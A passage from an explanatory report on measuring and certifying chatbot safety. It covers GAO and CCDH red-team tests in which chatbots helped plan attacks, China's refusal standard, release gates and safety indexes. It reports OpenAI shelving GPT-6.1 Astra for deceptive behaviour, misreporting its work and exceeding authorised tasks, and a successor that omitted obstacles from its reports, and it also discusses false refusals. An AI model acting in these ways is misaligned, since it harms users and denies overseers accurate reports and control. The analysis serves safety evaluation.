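The tests also didn't measure how much the chatbots helped. Anthropic objected that GAO hadn't compared the results with what a person could find without AI. GAO wrote in its summary that the platforms turned existing information into plans within hours instead of weeks or months, but it told Anthropic that measuring any gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope. The tests therefore don't support that comparison. A controlled study would give the same task to one group with a chatbot and another with only a search engine.

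OpenAI's response illustrates how a system can have a low failure rate and still be attacked successfully. The company replayed the requests behind 325 responses, and FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, the failure rate by OpenAI's count was about 1%. GAO maintained that ChatGPT had nevertheless provided information that could be used in an attack.

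Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The investigators assembled their plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that the report didn't always separate these. As with the romance scam, each answer may look harmless on its own. The failure rate per answer would then be low and accurate, but it would not measure the danger of the answers combined.

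All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI found that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives when given the requests from the tests, but no outsider verified this. Replaying old requests also favours the new model, because the investigators had adapted their prompts to the old model's answers and would presumably have adapted them to the new model's as well.

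GAO tested finished products through user accounts, so its results reflect each company's whole safety configuration. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that its moderation varies by account type and that it treats paid US accounts, which GAO used, as lower risk than free or foreign ones. If so, a certificate for Grok would have to name the account type, because two people who send the same request to the same model may face different safeguards.

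A larger investigation shows the differences between products more clearly. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN created accounts for 13-year-olds and collected more than 700 responses from ten chatbots. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports that eight of the ten helped the supposed teenagers plan violent attacks, and that Perplexity and Meta AI did so in nearly every interaction. If the responses were split evenly, there would be about 70 per chatbot, which is enough to distinguish a product that almost always helps from one that seldom does, but not enough to show that any of them is safe.

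### What observation can't settle

The companies in the GAO tests had the full record of the conversations, but their reactions were still hard to interpret. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two removed parts of the chat histories after the investigators had already seen the answers, and IBTimes UK reports that the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

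Successful misuse can easily go unnoticed. In the example with a million requests, the filter let five harmful ones through. If reviewers read 1,000 requests chosen at random from the 994,905 it allowed, they would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing even one of the five. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 450,000. Reviewers can do better by searching for suspicious topics or accounts, but then they find only the kinds of misuse they thought to search for.

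Nobody outside the company knows how many harmful requests it receives, and the company has only an estimate. Correcting for a judge's mistakes doesn't solve this, because when harmful requests are rare, a small error in the assumed false-block rate greatly changes the result. The filter in the example blocked 0.51% of all requests. With the correct false-block rate of 0.50%, the correction gives about 100 harmful requests in a million. An assumed rate of 0.49% would give about 206, and 0.51% would give zero.

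The hospital can plant requests, as GAO did, to measure part of what its logs don't record. Suppose two colleagues send 60 forbidden requests from ordinary staff accounts over a month, and the assistant blocks 57. The 95% interval for the share blocked would be about 86% to 99%. This estimate applies to requests like theirs. The test doesn't measure how many other staff are misusing the assistant, or show whether any of them have found a better way to get past it.

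False refusals can disappear from the logs too, because people who keep getting refused may stop asking. Suppose 100 hospital staff each ask the assistant ten questions a week. It refuses 40% of the questions from five poisons specialists and 0.5% of everyone else's, so the overall refusal rate is about 2.5%. If the specialists stop using the assistant, the rate drops to 0.5%, although the assistant hasn't changed. To notice this, the hospital would have to check which staff had stopped using the assistant and ask them why.

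## Staged tests in use: standards, indexes and release decisions

An operator must decide whether to release a system before seeing how people will use it, and some schemes tie that decision to pass marks. China's national standard for generative AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets pass marks for refusing harmful questions and for answering harmless ones. Maiorano's *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a marketing assistant whose new builds had to meet five pass marks. Banterhearts' *Phase 6 Decision Whitepaper* (2026) sets out five layers of checks for the server settings of small models. None of these schemes has gates for all three of reproducibility, adversarial robustness and false refusal.

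| Scheme | Who runs it | Gate 1: reproducibility | Gate 2: attacks | Gate 3: false refusal | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese standard | The provider or an outside assessor | No repeated runs | Documents and logs only | At most 5% | The service is non-compliant |
| Release gate | The developer | No repeated runs | Part of a 95% safety mark | No separate mark | The developer holds or rejects the build |
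| Serving certificate | Whoever runs the server | Compares server settings | No limit on attack success | Counts changes only | A narrower claim or more checking |

### China's two question banks

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion and supports their official registration. The assessor needs one bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it must not refuse. The first bank covers 17 risks, including incitement to subvert state power and discrimination by age or health. The second covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender, occupation and health.

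Assessors draw at least 300 questions at random from each bank and check the answers by hand. The service should refuse at least 95% of the must-refuse questions and at most 5% of the others, so a model that refuses everything or answers everything fails. Because the banks share subjects, a model that refuses every question about ethnicity would also lose marks.

The government decides which questions are legitimate, and the listed risks include harming the national image. An operator elsewhere could keep the test design but write different questions. The pharmacy, for example, might pair a request for help poisoning someone with a question about how to treat poisoning.

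The 5% limit allows 15 false refusals in 300 questions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7.6%. A service that wrongly refuses 7% of such questions would pass about one time in ten. To establish that the true rate is under 5%, the assessor could accept at most 8 false refusals.

The choice of questions probably matters more than this sampling error, as the gap between Jordan's results on XSTest and FalseReject suggests. The standard requires at least 20 questions on each listed subject, but a provider that tests itself can still choose easy ones.

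Both pass marks for refusal come from an appendix labelled "for reference". On refusal, the main text says only that a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, and must answer all others. It also requires that at least 90% of sampled answers contain none of 31 listed risks. Assessors check this on at least 1,000 questions by hand and at least 1,000 with keyword lists or classifiers. A refusal would normally contain none of these risks, so an overly cautious model could do well on this measure. The must-not-refuse question bank tests for that excessive caution.

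For medical information services, the 31 risks include grossly inaccurate answers and answers that can't help the user. The pharmacy could copy this to catch wrong doses. The rule for specialised models might suit it less. If a model's field doesn't involve one of the listed subjects, such as history, the assessor may leave that subject out of the must-not-refuse bank but must then add it to the must-refuse bank. In that case, a pharmacy assistant would lose a mark for correctly answering a question about the Ming dynasty.

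The standard sets no limit on how often attacks may succeed, so a service could pass even if a well-known jailbreak defeats its filter. Providers must monitor inputs for adversarial attacks, and assessors check that the detection plans and logs exist. Providers must also announce that they will suspend service to users who repeatedly enter illegal content, which limits how often an attacker can try.

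A provider complies with an item only if it meets every result required for that item. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given competition and rapid releases in China's AI industry.

### A release gate that stopped two builds

Maiorano studied a company's internal assistant for marketing and analytics. Each time a developer merged new code into the main version, an automated run tested the new build on a bank of scenarios. The system let the build go forward if it met all five marks, rejected it if any measure fell below 70% of its mark, and otherwise sent it to an engineer for review.

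| Measure | Pass mark | Rejected below |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80% | 56% |
| Context kept across turns in research tasks | 90% | 63% |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% |
| Answers that cite evidence where needed | 80% | 56% |
| Time within which 95% of responses arrive | 15 seconds | – |

Over four weeks and 38 runs, the gate rejected two builds, both early on, because they had stopped citing evidence in too many answers. Maiorano recalculated the verdicts without the evidence requirement and found that both builds would have gone forward, so they must have met the safety requirement, and a gate that tested only safety would have released them.

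The safety mark is less strict than it sounds. A build that failed 30% of its safety tests would go to an engineer for review instead of being rejected automatically, and a team with a deadline might find reasons to release it. The hospital could keep a review zone for slow responses but should reject any build that misses a safety mark.

The bank was also small. It grew from 59 to 133 scenarios during the study, and only some of them tested safety. Even if all 133 had been safety tests and the build had passed every one, the true failure rate could have been as high as 2.2%. Because the bank grew, it is also hard to compare builds, since the same score at two points in the study came from different sets of scenarios.

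Maiorano set the pass marks below what the assistant already achieved. For example, the pass mark for task completion was 80%, although earlier runs had completed about 92–95% of tasks. Such marks are good for detecting a sudden fault, but they don't establish that the usual level is good enough. The pharmacy should base its pass marks on the harm a failure would do.

False refusals have no separate pass mark. They would lower the share of tasks completed, but the assistant could refuse almost a fifth of legitimate tasks and still pass if it made no other mistakes.

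A check on 60 cases found little agreement between the gate and a language model acting as judge, with a kappa of 0.13. Maiorano attributes the disagreements to slow responses and requests sent to the wrong agent, problems the judge couldn't see in the text. The judge also found poor answers that the gate had missed. The two methods seem to complement each other, but their low agreement is no evidence that either one labels answers correctly.

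### A certificate for an 8-bit cache

The serving certificate comes from the same project as Kadadekar's batching studies, and the project published it without peer review. It covers models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on one version of vLLM. The main question was whether an operator could store the key-value cache in 8 bits instead of 16 without changing what the model refuses. The checks build on each other:

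- Layer 1 measures how well two judges agree. If their kappa is below 0.70, at least three judges have to vote on each answer.
- Layer 2 looks for changes in the wording of refusals. It also checks speculative decoding, a way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft the text.
- Layer 3 checks whether a measured gain in speed survives a change of software version.
- Layer 4 repeats the safety comparison on models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.
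- Layer 5 repeats it with different batch sizes, cache settings and temperatures.

A shortfall usually leads to a narrower claim or a method that needs more resources, not to rejection. The judges' agreement (kappa) was 0.69, so the project switched to a vote by three judges. At Layer 3, an update to one software component cut a measured speed gain from 62.8% to 0.8%, so the project dropped its claims about speed across versions but kept its claims about safety. This approach makes sense for measurement problems but not for harmful answers, because changing the scoring method doesn't make it acceptable for an assistant to explain how to poison a patient.

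Banterhearts declares Layer 5 passed without having run Layer 4, although under the white paper's rule a claim counts as supported only when every layer below it has passed. Banterhearts deals with this by limiting the certificate to models of up to 4 billion parameters. The limit matters because the larger Qwen-2.5-7B lost refusals with vLLM's 8-bit cache in tests by Xu and colleagues.

The project ran each prompt with both caches and counted the pairs in which only one response was a refusal. There were none among the 8,976 pairs for harmful prompts and 133 (1.1%) among the 11,778 pairs for harmless prompts from XSTest. Changes towards refusal were nearly twice as common as changes towards an answer. This net increase in refusals came from Qwen 2.5, while the Llama and Phi models changed more often towards an answer.

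Stable verdicts on harmful prompts can still be unsafe, so the refusal rate matters too. Banterhearts reports a safe rate of 100% for both caches, which is surprising for such small models, since Larsen's Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 81.3% of harmful requests that came partly from the same collection. The scoring in Banterhearts may have been too lenient, which could have hidden changes as well as failures.

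Layer 5 also passed narrowly. The effect of the 8-bit cache varied by 2.99 percentage points across server settings, just under the limit of 3. A confidence interval around 2.99 would almost certainly extend beyond that limit, so the result doesn't establish equivalence. Banterhearts ran only 12 of the 72 possible combinations of settings, because it changed one setting at a time, but it tells operators to rely on the certificate for every combination of the tested settings.

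### Gates against averages

Public indexes usually combine test results into one number instead of requiring a pass on each test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces a Safety Index built from five evaluations. The company, which compares AI models, combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the first. One of the evaluations tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests under common adversarial techniques.

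A made-up version with a weight of two to one shows how this can differ from a gate. If $H$ is the percentage of harmful requests refused and $C$ the percentage of harmless requests answered, the score is

$$S = \frac{2H + C}{3}$$

| System | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score | Gate of 85% on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 70% | 88.7 | Fails |
| B | 88% | 88% | 88.0 | Passes |
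| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 66.7 | Fails |

System A ranks above system B even though it refuses three in ten harmless requests. With these weights, one extra point of correct refusal offsets two points of lost service. In the pharmacy, where nearly all questions are legitimate, staff would probably stop using system A within days.

But system A may be better to build on. Its $d'$, which measures how cleanly refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, is about 2.6, compared with 2.35 for system B. Signal detection theory suggests that if system A's maker loosened its threshold, it could reach about 90% on both measures and pass the gate. An average can help a buyer choose a model, but people deciding on a release need to know whether the configuration meets each requirement as it stands.

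Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgement. This avoids many disputes about labels. The company tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety filters. This reasonably approximates an attacker who runs the model himself. A hospital that puts a filter around an open-weight model would need a separate test of that configuration.

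Averages can also hide a failure in one area. *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes a Risk Index that averages six tests of high-risk behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. A model that scored 0 on five tests and 60 on the sixth would get 10, the same as a model that scored 10 on all six. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an overall grade that weights every dimension equally, which can hide a failure in the same way.

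Scale AI ranks models on Fortress by their risk score alone and prints the false-refusal score next to it in brackets. A model that refused everything would therefore come first.

Gates also have a weakness, since tiny differences can decide the outcome. With a threshold of 85%, a system at 84.9% fails and one at 85.1% passes, though with a few hundred questions the difference is mostly chance. Publishing the counts helps by showing readers how close each result was. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard avoids averages only because it tests just for attacks.

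### The model that OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October. In the tests, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September.

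None of the pharmacy's three gates would have found these problems, because flip rates, attack success and false refusals don't show whether a model does more than its user authorised or reports its work honestly. This gap matters less for an assistant that only answers questions. If the hospital let the assistant order drugs, it would need a fourth gate, with tasks that could lead the assistant to place an order nobody approved.

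The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch because of test results, but it shows less about how the decision was made. According to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the Journal's report didn't name them. Without knowing the tests and the scores, outsiders can't tell whether the model missed a limit OpenAI had set in advance or whether managers judged the results afterwards.

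Comparing a model with its predecessor is useful, but it is a poor substitute for a fixed passing score. If the rule allowed each release to score one point lower than the last, the score could fall ten points over ten releases without any of them failing.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after dropping GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's safety test report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new Astra and a sister model, Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A similar problem was one of the reasons OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1. A published pass mark would have shown whether the new lapse was less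 serious or OpenAI weighed it differently.

### Order and retesting

According to the same system card, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI made a late change to both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Such a change can also affect legitimate requests, so a false-refusal rate measured before it wouldn't describe the models that customers received.

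The pharmacy could run into the opposite problem. Suppose the assistant passes an adversarial test with an attack success rate of 0.5% but then refuses 6% of legitimate questions, twice what Gate 3 allows. The hospital loosens the filter. False refusals fall to 2%, so the assistant passes Gate 3, but attack success rises to 3%. If attempts are independent, an attacker now has an even chance of success after 23 attempts instead of 138.

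The hospital would have a pass for each gate, but no single configuration has passed both. The earlier adversarial result no longer counts because it came from testing the stricter filter. The new configuration has to go through Gate 2 again, with fresh prompts and within the number of tries the hospital fixed beforehand.

Stored results can replace part of the new test. If the hospital kept the filter's score for every prompt, it can apply a new threshold to those scores and see which prompts would now get through. It still has to send those prompts to the model, because the old filter blocked them before the model could answer. The hospital can't reuse the experts' results, because the experts chose each attempt in response to the old filter.

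To avoid repeated rounds of this, the hospital can look for a threshold that satisfies both gates before the official tests, using prompts that it won't use again. Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of whether such a threshold exists. To refuse 95% of harmful requests and only 5% of harmless ones, as in the Chinese standard, a system needs a $d'$ of about 3.3. Gupta and Tanwisuth's models averaged about 2.4, so no rewording of the system prompt would bring an average model to that level. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's tiered filter refused 94.4% of harmful requests and 4.0% of harmless ones on their prompts, a $d'$ of just over 3.3. That narrowly misses the 95% requirement, but a slightly stricter threshold might meet both requirements.

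The order of the gates doesn't change which configurations pass, as long as nobody alters the configuration along the way. It does change the cost, because a configuration that fails early doesn't go on to the later tests. If gate $i$ costs $c_i$ and a configuration fails it with probability $f_i$, independently of the others, the expected cost of one pass through the sequence is

$$c_1 + (1-f_1)\,c_2 + (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\,c_3$$

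The cheapest order starts with the test that has the highest ratio of failure rate $f$ to cost $c$. Suppose the reproducibility test costs $500 and fails 10% of configurations, the adversarial test costs $20,000 and fails 30%, and the false-refusal test costs $1,000 and fails 40%. Running them in that order costs $19,130 on average. Moving the adversarial test to the end lowers the average to $12,200.

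Starting with false refusals would save another $100, but reproducibility is still the better place to start, because the hospital can use the flip rate from that test to decide how many times to run each prompt in the other two. If the experts go last, they also attack a configuration already shown to be able to serve the staff, so the hospital has less reason to change it after they finish.

### Changes that end a certificate

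The schemes differ in what triggers a retest. The Standardization Administration of China requires providers to have a procedure for a new in-house assessment after "important" updates, so a provider could avoid reassessment by calling an update minor. Maiorano's gate ran after every merge. Banterhearts lists the conditions of the certificate, including model size, vLLM version, number format and text length, and tells operators to rerun the relevant layer if any of them changes.

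Retesting everything after every small change would be too expensive for most hospitals. The evidence on how configurations fail suggests a graded rule:

| Change | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|
| New model version | Rerun all three gates |
| New system prompt, filter or threshold | Rerun all three gates |
| New temperature, cache precision or server software | Rerun Gate 1 and compare refusals on both kinds of request with the old setup; rerun the other gates if either rate moves beyond its margin |
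| New group of users | Rerun Gate 3 with their questions |
| Access to new documents or tools | Rerun all three gates, with new tasks that use them |
| A published jailbreak that works on the assistant | Withdraw the certificate, fix the fault and rerun all three gates |
| New judge | Relabel the stored answers |

A published jailbreak belongs in the table even though the assistant hasn't changed. The certificate would still accurately record the old test, but staff would be relying on it for protection that no longer exists. Changing the judge doesn't affect what the assistant does, but it can change the measured rates enough to turn a pass into a failure.

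Because a provider can update its model or filters without notice, the hospital also needs an alarm. Each day, the hospital could send the assistant 100 prompts drawn from a large set with known verdicts and count how many verdicts differ from the record. Suppose ordinary variation changes 1% of verdicts and an unannounced update changes 5%. An alarm that goes off at four or more changes will catch the update on the first day about 74% of the time, but it will also go off without cause on about 2% of days, or roughly seven times a year. An assistant whose verdicts vary more would need a higher alarm level or more prompts, which is another reason to start with Gate 1.

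The alarm can't detect better attacks, because attacks can improve while the assistant stays the same. A certificate therefore also needs an expiry date. The Chinese standard's reference methods call for new test questions at least once a month and new filter keywords at least once a week. A hospital could hardly repeat 20 hours of expert work that often, but it could add newly published attacks to an automated search each month and bring the experts back once or twice a year.

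As with Grok's account types, a certificate for GPT-6.2 Astra would have to name the version it covers. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI planned to offer a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small group it approves separately.
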